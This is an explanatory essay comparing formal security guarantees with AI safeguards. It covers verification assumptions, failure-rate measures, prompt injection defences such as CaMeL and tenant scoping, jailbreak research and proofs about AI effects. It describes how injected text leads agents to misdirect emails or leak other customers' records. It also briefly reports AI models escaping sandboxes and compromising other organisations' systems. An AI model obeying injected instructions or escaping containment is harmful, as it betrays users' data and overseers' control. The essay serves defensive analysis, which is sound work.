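# How Often Supposedly Absolute Security Guarantees Fail in Practice

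## What a security guarantee promises and how it can fail

A security guarantee is a claim that a stated bad event E cannot happen if assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold. The event might be a program reading memory that does not belong to it, or one user's process changing another's data. The claim has this form whether engineers back it with hardware that keeps programs apart, machine-checked proofs about programs, or something else.

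People who repeat a security guarantee tend to leave out its assumptions. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that paired seL4, an operating-system kernel with a well-known correctness proof, with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free" (*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, 2018). The project's own FAQ explained that the proofs do not promise this. Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions behind a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy, which the holder discovers after the disaster.

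If E happens anyway, then either some assumption was false or nobody had proved that the assumptions rule out E. An investigator can therefore, at least in principle, trace any broken guarantee to a particular false assumption or gap in the proof.

### Formal verification

The strongest guarantees about software come from formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) explains why testing is weaker. A failing test shows that a program is wrong, but passing tests cannot show that it is right, because untried inputs remain. A proof can cover every input. However, a failed proof attempt does not show that the program is incorrect, because the tool may have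 been unable to decide.

A specification may cover everything relevant about a program's behaviour, which specialists call full functional correctness, or it may rule out only a single kind of fault, such as arithmetic overflow. A program verified against either kind of specification can be called "formally verified", and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use the phrase for many different things.

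The proof is usually a long text in a formal language. A person or an AI model writes it with the help of a program called a proof assistant. A small component of that assistant, the kernel, checks every step, so users need to trust only the kernel, not the author. However, the proof is about a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. Whether the real machine behaves like the model is an empirical question that no proof can settle.

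### A program that never reads outside its buffer

A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory. A program that reads past the end of one may crash or pick up whatever data lies next to it. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) gives a small example of a proof that rules out this fault.

Their imaginary library has three functions, which open a stream of data in a buffer, read the next chunk, and close the stream. A cursor marks how far the library has read. If the buffer holds *c* bytes, the cursor is at *p*, and the caller asks for *r* bytes, the library should copy min(*r*, *c* − *p*) bytes so that it never reads past the end of the data. The code mistakenly copies min(*r*, *c*) instead.

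On the first read, *p* is zero, so the two expressions are equal and nothing goes wrong. But if the buffer holds 64 bytes and a caller reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more, the second copy starts at byte 40 and ends at byte 80, sixteen bytes past the end of the buffer.

Suppose the specification comes from a fuzz harness, a short test program that feeds automatically generated inputs to a library. This harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The theorem states that the harness never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes. It is true, and a proof checker is right to accept it. Most people would take the proof to mean that the library never crashes on such inputs, but that is false for any program that reads from a stream twice, as programs routinely do.

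Lim and colleagues wrote the example in response to a real project, which Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In that project, the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, taking the specifications from existing fuzz harnesses.

Suppose an engineer then corrects the faulty line and proves the stronger claim that no legal sequence of calls ever reads outside the buffer. That guarantee still depends on assumptions at seven layers.

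| Layer | What the guarantee assumes | The failure that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem covers the event people care about, in every way they use the program | Specification gap: the theorem covers one read, and users read twice |
| Proof checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | Soundness bug: the checker accepts a proof of a false statement |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source code prescribes | Miscompilation: the compiler removes or alters the bounds check |
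| Runtime | The supporting code that allocates memory and reads files is correct | Runtime bug: the program gets a smaller buffer than it requested |
| Processor | The processor follows its formal model and leaves no traces outside it | Hardware flaw or leak: the processor runs ahead of the bounds check |
| Memory | A memory cell changes only when something writes to it | Disturbance error: a stored size or cursor changes by itself |
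| Threat model | The attacker can do only what the list of attacker abilities allows | Attack outside the model: the attacker measures time, say, when the model has no clock |

Proofs differ in what they assume. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler is correct, while a proof about the finished machine code does not. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool checks the kernel's compiled code against its source on some processor types, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The same document lists what they must still trust: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly in the ARM version, some 1,200 lines of boot code, cache management, and devices that can write directly to memory. Reviewers can examine those parts, and researchers elsewhere have verified similar ones. Some layer must always be assumed, however, and the seL4 developers write that "there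 are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, gives a recent example for the runtime row. The program was lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. An AI agent with testing tools found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. When a program asked for an enormous amount of memory, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved a tiny buffer for a huge read. Lean (2026) fixed the fault in a release on 14 April.

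Murray and van Oorschot illustrate how the processor can fail with two lines of code. The first line checks that an index lies inside an array, and the second reads the array at that index. As written, the code never reads outside the array. But modern processors save time by guessing the result of the check and starting the read early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the value, but the read has already changed the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker may be able to detect the change. Memory fails differently under Rowhammer, an effect in which heavy activity in one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. In both cases the theorems remain true of their models, but the models do not accurately describe the machine.

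### The trusted computing base and the verification boundary

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces the concept to a 1981 paper by John Rushby, whose idea was to reduce the security of a whole system to that of a few of its parts. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term more broadly in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which includes all the mechanisms that enforce a security policy, whether or not anyone has proved them correct. In both usages, a component is "trusted" because the system depends on it, even if it is badly written.

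For the library proofs that Lim and colleagues examined, the trusted computing base has three parts: the harness with its theorem, the formal models of the processor and of Linux processes, and the proof checker together with the computer it runs on. The proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, are not part of it, because the checker verifies them.

The verification boundary separates proved code from the rest of the system, and it can fall inside a single product. In lean-zip, the proofs covered compression and decompression, but the module that reads archive headers had no theorems, and a header declaring an impossible size could make it crash. Failures can also occur at the boundary itself, when proved code relies on a wrong description of its surroundings. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, describes a protocol that was proved on the assumption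 that the network never loses packets. A single lost packet could halt the system. The notes recommend moving the boundary outwards and testing whatever stays beyond it.

A written list of assumptions is useful even when one of them is false, because reviewers can see from it where to look. In 2012, the researchers who proved that the seL4 kernel keeps secrets apart warned that their theorem might miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel on the type of processor the proof covered.

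### Deterministic does not mean correct

Determinism guarantees only that a program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The faulty read function above is deterministic, yet two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte buffer overrun it by 16 bytes every time, on every computer that runs the code as written.

Tests ran lean-zip about 105 million times and found four inputs that crashed it. That ratio reflects how hard it was for the testing tools to find such an input. An attacker who already has one can make the unrepaired program fail every time it opens the file. The same repeatability lets an engineer reproduce the fault, correct it and confirm that the input no longer causes a crash.

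Builders of AI systems combine two kinds of protection. A probabilistic safeguard is a trained model behaviour or a classifier that stops most but not all bad inputs. Deterministic enforcement is a rule that ordinary code applies outside the AI model, giving the same answer to the same request every time. For example, a mail program might refuse to send anything to addresses outside a company, whatever the model outputs. The rule can still be the wrong one, for instance if a permitted address forwards its mail to outsiders. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input is still probabilistic in this sense if it misses some bad inputs and no one can list in advance which.

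Both kinds of protection are used against prompt injection, an attack in which text in material an AI model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The text might be in a web page or an email that a user asks an assistant to summarise. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the problem to language models themselves, which have no inherent separation between instructions and data. It calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that can be tricked into misusing its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Microsoft (2025) defends against the attack with detectors and specially marked inputs, and deterministically blocks known methods of smuggling data out. Microsoft advises developers to expect that some attacks will succeed.

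Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. An NCSC official quoted by The Record wrote that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" and that no product can fully remove it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the same official said that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. Verified systems also carry residual risk, because an assumption may be false. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the chance of this without a large body of observations.

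### Four quantities that share the name "failure rate"

The comparability argument holds that an AI safeguard is acceptable once its residual risk is no greater than the risk already accepted in conventional systems. This encourages people to compare failure rates, but "failure rate" can mean at least four different quantities, and the buffer bug gives a different number for each.

*Defects per amount of code* is the number of known mistakes divided by the size of the program. The example library has one bug in 19 lines, or about 53 per thousand lines. The figure depends on how hard people have looked for bugs, and it doesn't measure how often the faulty line runs.

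*The share of devices affected* is the fraction of machines, chips or installations that have the flaw. The buffer bug is present in 100 per cent of devices with that version of the library. A physical flaw can be present in only some chips of the same design.

*Failures per hour of use* measures how often a program fails in operation. A program that reads each stream once will never fail, however long it runs. Another that reads a thousand 64-byte streams an hour, in chunks of 40 bytes, will overrun the buffer a thousand times an hour. This measure suits failures caused by wear or accident, where nobody chooses the inputs. If someone can choose them, the rate can stay at zero for years and then jump on the day that person learns which input triggers the failure.

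*Successes per attack attempt* applies only when there is an attacker. For the buffer bug, the rate is one if the attacker can cause the second read and wants only the overrun, and zero if the attacker cannot cause that read. For a probabilistic safeguard, the rate is usually between zero and one. Published attack success rates may be percentages of attempts or of attacked cases. For example, if an attacker tries ten messages on each of twenty assistants and gets one message through on half of them, the rate is 5 per cent of attempts and 50 per cent of assistants.

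The gap between those last two figures widens as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one per cent per attempt, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent. If a classifier recognises a message, ten rewordings of it may all fail. In an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, each failure can help the attacker improve the next attempt.

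## The case that AI safeguards need only match conventional systems

If every conventional guarantee carries some residual risk, it seems inconsistent to demand that AI safeguards carry none. Under the comparability argument, they need only match conventional systems. The strongest form of the argument has four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *No deployed security guarantee is absolute.* The evidence is the failure record of verified programs, compilers, proof checkers, memory chips and processors.
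2. *People reasonably accept the risk that remains.* This depends on how institutions set acceptable risk, and on how much harm past failures did.
3. *One scale can measure the residual risk of both AI safeguards and conventional systems.* Published attack success rates bear on this, and so does the difficulty of comparing them with defects per line or failures per hour.
4. *Equal risk deserves equal treatment.* This is partly a moral claim. Evidence matters where two systems with the same risk differ in some other respect, such as whether an engineer can repair the fault.

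If all four hold, an AI safeguard that is no riskier than accepted conventional systems is acceptable too.

Suppose a company's document store leaks a confidential file about once every ten years, and the company tolerates this. If an AI assistant would leak equally sensitive files at the same rate, the company cannot consistently keep the store but reject the assistant for its leaks. This assumes the assistant replaces the store. A company that runs both should expect about two leaks every ten years, which it may not be willing to tolerate.

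The argument does not claim that any existing AI safeguard meets the standard. Because risk includes severity, a safeguard that fails often could still meet it if each failure did little harm. Several writers on AI security make parts of the argument, usually for their own purposes, but none of those discussed here makes all of it.

### Accepting the risk that remains

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, repeats a security maxim that "no system is completely foolproof" in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, makes a similar point about lists of technical controls and tells organisations to evaluate the residual risk and add measures until it is acceptable. Someone can agree with both papers on this without using conventional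 software as the benchmark for acceptable risk.

Budgeting for risk predates AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group that advises the US government on science and national security, proposed that decisions about access explicitly include an acceptable level of risk. According to *RATION* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, later work mostly stopped at concepts and designs. Budgeting for risk requires at least a modest version of premise 3, because people can't budget for a risk that nobody has quantified.

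People accept a small, known risk when they fly on commercial airlines. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts it at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But Barak uses aviation as a warning, because reaching that rate took decades and AI is developing faster than the institutions that would have to make it safe.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) predicts that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved". The company wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so ordinary software caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends giving an agent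 the same controls that a human in its position should have.

This resembles premise 4, but it calls for equal controls, which don't necessarily produce equal risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that companies can train people to recognise scams, while only OpenAI can repair its model. On this reading, the comparison suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do. The refund cap partly answers the objection because it limits the loss whether a person or an agent is deceived. It would not help where a single permitted action does all the damage, such as sending one secret document to the wrong person.

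### Overbuilding and layered defence

The Economist's *Why AI coders need to start thinking like mechanical engineers* (2025) describes how engineers in Victorian England overbuilt because their iron was often poor and they could not be sure of its properties. Some of their structures have lasted for centuries. The article recommends that AI engineers likewise build in safety margins, tolerate some risk and state error rates. They might use a more powerful model than a task needs, because it is harder to trick. They might also limit how many queries a model takes from outside sources, based on the damage a malicious query could do, and restrict the access of any model that handles secrets.

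A stronger model makes a successful attack less likely, while limits on queries and access reduce the damage from an attack that succeeds, however it is worded. The analogy with iron fits these limits better than it fits the stronger model. An attacker searches for inputs that the model still mishandles, whereas bad iron was not directed at the weakest girder. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, rejects the analogy for security for this reason.

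The Economist also uses a bridge, not a program, as its benchmark. It contrasts AI with conventional software, whose vulnerabilities it says go away when programmers fix them. That contrast does not support the claim that AI and conventional software deserve the same treatment.

The essay *Securing Agentic AI Is a Probabilistic Problem* compares AI safeguards with conventional systems and argues that containment, the ordinary software that confines an AI agent, has bugs too. Designers should therefore treat every layer as fallible and reduce the probability that all the layers fail together.

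ChatGPT's defences against data theft show how such layers fit together. Attackers most often try to persuade the assistant to send secrets from a conversation to an outsider. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its safety training. If an attacker persuades it, a mechanism called Safe Url is designed to detect that the assistant is about to send out information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either blocks the transmission or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. An attacker has to defeat the training and the detector, and sometimes an attentive user. The chance that all the layers fail equals the product of their individual failure probabilities only if they fail independently.

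### Vassilev's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, gives a theoretical reason to think that AI safeguards will always leave some risk. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. "Guardrails" here covers almost every protection a developer could add, including cleaned training data, safety training, filters, limits on tools, and monitoring.

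The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It follows Gregory Chaitin's later form of the theorem, which concerns the lengths of programs. Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in full in an earlier version of the paper.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

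Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs could verify this statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof. The program needs only fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs *x*, which contradicts the verified statement. So the checker cannot verify any such statement, although infinitely many are true. A second theorem is meant to cover real models, which limit the length of prompts but still accept far too many for anyone to test them all.

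Vassilev infers from this, in one sentence, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system, which means getting it to produce what its guardrails should block. This does not follow, because the statements that the checker cannot verify are about the lengths of programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining those lengths. A filter that refuses every prompt is also finite, and no prompt gets past it. It would be useless, but it shows that the conclusion needs a further condition, such as a requirement to let harmless prompts through.

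*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes this trade-off precise for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle uses programs built around such puzzles to prove that no gatekeeper relying on evidence a machine can check will admit every safe program while blocking every unsafe one.

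A gatekeeper can still keep out every forbidden program if it also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle notes that the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. Theorems of this kind therefore do not establish premise 1, because a sufficiently restrictive safeguard can be perfect in theory.

Attempts to break deployed models give more direct evidence that their safeguards have gaps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said their team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

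### What a bypass costs

Even if every system has a bypass, some bypasses are much harder to find than others. A four-digit padlock and 128-bit encryption can both be broken by trying every possibility. A thief who tries one combination a second will open the padlock in under three hours, while an attacker testing a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

Vassilev's practical advice depends on this distinction. His proof does not show how to construct a bypass, so defenders can still make one harder to find. According to NIST, Vassilev wants to force people attacking AI systems to look for "zero-days", flaws that nobody else knows about. In conventional software, finding and using these has often taken the resources of a state. He recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update guardrails against them, and that operators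 limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, sets a slightly different target of raising the cost of an attack well above what the attacker would gain. The two targets differ for a rich attacker with little to gain, who would give up long before running out of money. A defender facing someone who wants to do damage whatever it costs needs Vassilev's target.

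Some models take more effort to jailbreak than others. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that one of its authors combined simple, publicly available techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. Vassilev's conclusion, if right, applies equally to all four models, so it cannot explain the difference. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* attributes improvements in robustness to effort and investment, and sees no evidence yet that greater intelligence is the main cause.

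How often a safeguard fails also depends on what an attacker knows. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. In another experiment, a generator took the code of a gatekeeper and wrote a program that obtained the gatekeeper's verdict and then did the opposite. All seven gatekeepers that did not run the program for the full time allowed gave the wrong verdict at each of eight time limits. Random tests can therefore produce a failure rate of zero for a safeguard that an informed attacker defeats every time, which is a problem for premise 3.

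Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that Vassilev's result concerns fixed guardrails, whereas real defenders repair theirs. They consider a system open to *N* attacks, where each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair works and no later update undoes it, the chance that at least one attack still works after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of finding each one per round, that chance is below 1 per cent after 225 rounds.

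The conditions are hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan cite earlier research in which further training disrupted a model's safety behaviour, so repairs do not always last. New attacks also become possible as models accept longer inputs and use more tools. If new attacks never stop appearing, defenders may eventually block each one and still be vulnerable to some attack at every moment.

Majumdar and Chavan then treat Vassilev's economic goal as a game. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and on repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker sees those choices and decides how hard to search. Majumdar and Chavan use this game to calculate the cheapest combination of spending that deters an attack. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten compromises without making them any less likely, so counting only successful attacks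 would not show this benefit.

It is uncertain whether attacks on AI will ever become as expensive as attacks on well-defended conventional software. But Microsoft's red team predicts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, which layered defences and more secure design have largely contained but not eliminated.

David C, the NCSC official who wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, doubts that such precedents apply. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web page reaches a database and runs as a command. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which ensure the database never treats the text as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, so an equivalent fix may never exist. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but better defaults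 arrived only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

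## The case for demanding guarantees

The history of SQL injection can also support a stricter standard than matching the security of conventional systems. Whenever Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues about the problem online, somebody says a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix is certain. Willison replies that parameterised queries protect a database completely against SQL injection. A programmer who applies them incorrectly can fix the mistake and restore full protection.

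Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Suppose a detector trained on past attacks catches 99 per cent of new ones, so that 10 of 1,000 test messages get through. An attacker will look for one of those ten and can then send it to every user of the same assistant, and the detector may miss it nearly every time. Willison's point applies best where attempts take little effort and one success is enough, and less to an agent that holds nothing worth stealing.

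Willison asks for a fix that works 100 per cent of the time "when applied correctly", and programmers make mistakes. His argument is therefore consistent with the premise that no deployed guarantee is absolute, but it is a reason to doubt that equal risk deserves equal treatment. Two companies might each have lost data once last year, one through a query without parameters and the other through a prompt that fooled its assistant. The first company can correct the query and stop every injection through it, however the attacker words it. The second can block the prompt, but a reworded version may still work.

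People who accept this reasoning disagree about what the guarantee should cover. Some want ordinary code to control which actions a model can take, while others want a proof about how those actions affect the world.

### Checking each action outside the model

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to take an ability away. Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Such an agent can read an attacker's instructions and send the attacker the data. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this, and Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove.

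But an assistant that answers email needs all three abilities. In a paper that Willison reviews in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept a loss of usefulness, because their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Deterministic enforcement is meant to preserve more usefulness by leaving the abilities in place and checking each use.

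1. The model proposes an action, such as sending a particular file to a particular address. It cannot carry out the action itself.
2. Ordinary code looks up what the user has permitted and where each part of the proposal came from.
3. The code allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.
4. If the answer is yes, a tool carries out the action.

An attacker who completely controls the model controls only the first step, so the worst outcome is the worst combination of actions that the check allows.

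Tracking where data came from matters because permissions alone are too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this tracking with a sandbox, which restricts what a whole program can do. If the sandbox permits email, a fooled agent can email secrets. Code that tracks the origin of data can block an email that would send text from a private file to an address from a stranger's message, while letting other emails through.

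CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can display a summary on the user's screen by referring to it as "summary 1", without receiving the summary's text.

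The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes cannot change the plan, but can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person.

To close the gap, CaMeL tracks where every value came from. In Willison's example, the user wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting, and Bob's address is in the latest email. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too. Before the reminder goes out, a policy written in ordinary code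 checks the tags. If the user already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user first.

Malicious text in the email can therefore change the address, but it cannot add a step to the program. If the policy trusts every colleague, the text could still redirect the reminder to the wrong one. It could also falsify a summary the user asked for, because showing the user a summary breaks no rule about where data may go.

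Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper itself says that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly for this reason and partly because people who get too many approval requests start approving everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he has not fully mastered Amazon's access permissions system. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

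A CaMeL policy judges one tool call at a time, which makes some rules awkward to express. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. An agent can break that rule without making a single forbidden call, simply by stopping too early. Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule such as

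Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host)),

which means that the agent never cuts a computer off from the network without approval. If the checker finds such a path, the privileged model uses it to revise the plan. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, including numbers that the real program would never reach, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not carry over to systems of several agents, and they propose a repair.

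### Removing the choice altogether

A permission check can work correctly and still release the wrong data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies services that keep many customers' data in one database, such as a management system shared by several hotels. A program that uses the service usually names the hotel whose records it wants, and the server checks that the user may see them. Suppose a manager responsible for three hotels asks an AI agent to work on one of them, and injected text causes the agent to request records from another of the three. The server releases the records because the manager is entitled to see them. Baig and colleagues describe the specification itself as the vulnerability, since the system behaves exactly as specified.

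If *E*(*p*) is the set of hotels that user *p* may see, a single successful injection exposes

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over every hotel *t* in *E*(*p*).

The usual check was adequate when the caller was a conventional program, because an attacker had to alter the program or steal its credentials to change which hotel it named. When the caller is a language model, its choice of hotel depends on everything it has read, which may include text the attacker wrote.

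Baig and colleagues' tool for fetching reservations accepts a status, a date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. The server determines which hotels are in scope from a signed credential, and code beneath the tool adds that restriction to every database query. The agent therefore cannot express a request for a hotel outside the scope. They assume that the attacker controls the model completely, so their argument does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

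Their formal goal is weaker than the hotel example suggests, since it confines an agent only to the set of hotels the credential covers. To keep the manager's agent to one hotel, the session must be limited to that hotel, as it was in their experiment.

Their argument rests on four written assumptions, and they state that it is not a machine-checked proof:

- All data leaves the system through the code that applies the restriction.
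- The credentials list the right hotels.
- Nothing changes the scope while a connection is open.
- No connection passes from one user to another.

The tool itself never accepted a request for another hotel, but in some trials agents reached another hotel's records by altering the stored scope, which the test set-up had left writable. Signing the scope blocks that route whatever an attacker writes, so it is the kind of repair Willison has in mind. The commercial system that Baig and colleagues measured had a different weakness. It applied the restriction in application code, so any other code that reached the database directly could read every customer's data. Baig and colleagues prefer to have the database enforce the restriction, but that requires changes to the production database that many teams cannot easily make.

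Enforcement outside the model is also useful when nobody has attacked the model. In October 2026, after several organisations disclosed that their AI models had escaped weak sandboxes and compromised other organisations' systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They call for more alignment research and want developers of models with hacking ability to adopt high-assurance containment, at first by disconnecting the models from the internet. Containment for a connected model has to permit some actions, and researchers can predict only to a limited extent whether those actions will cause a security failure.

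### Proving limits on an AI system's effects

Enforcement code can establish whether an agent has permission to open a sluice gate, but not whether opening it would flood a town. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for guarantees about such effects. Their approach requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

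Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir that holds at most 100 units of water. In the world model, between 0 and 10 units flow in each hour, and the gates can release up to 12. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. If the level is 95 and the AI system proposes to release 3 units, the level could reach 95 + 10 − 3 = 102, so the verifier rejects the proposal. It would accept a release of 5 units, which keeps the level at or below 100. The gates can always release as much as flows in, so a safe choice always exists. In the model, the reservoir never overflows, however the AI system arrives at its proposals.

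A quantitative guarantee can be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof that covers every case, a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. Suppose the inflow exceeds 10 units in at most one hour in a million. The reservoir can overflow only if such an hour occurs, so the chance of an overflow in a year of 8,760 hours is at most 0.88 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide collectively whether such a risk is low enough.

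Dalrymple and colleagues are closer to the comparability argument than Willison is. They hold that AI systems as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices should meet standards at least as strict. They accept standards expressed as a number of harmful events per year, but doubt that developers can show by testing alone that an AI system meets them. They point out that OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

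It is hard to establish a low failure rate by testing, even without an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without one. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

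Bridges are their example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The Economist pointed to engineers of the same era when it recommended generous safety margins. The two recommendations are compatible, but without a theory of the load, a builder has to guess how large the margin should be.

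### Whether proof only moves the difficulty

If a storm brings 20 units of water an hour, the reservoir may overflow even though the theorem about it remains true. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that with a world model and a specification, "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

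Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it is impossible to analyse the inside of an AI model this way. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the conclusions would no longer apply to the real model. Biology is harder still. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds estimates would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

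Other critics raise practical problems. Even a perfect model of the human body would need detailed measurements of an actual body as its starting point. A buyer would need some way to confirm that the machine they received matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Engineers who verified software for a Mars lander proved only that the code was free of certain faults, not that the craft would land safely.

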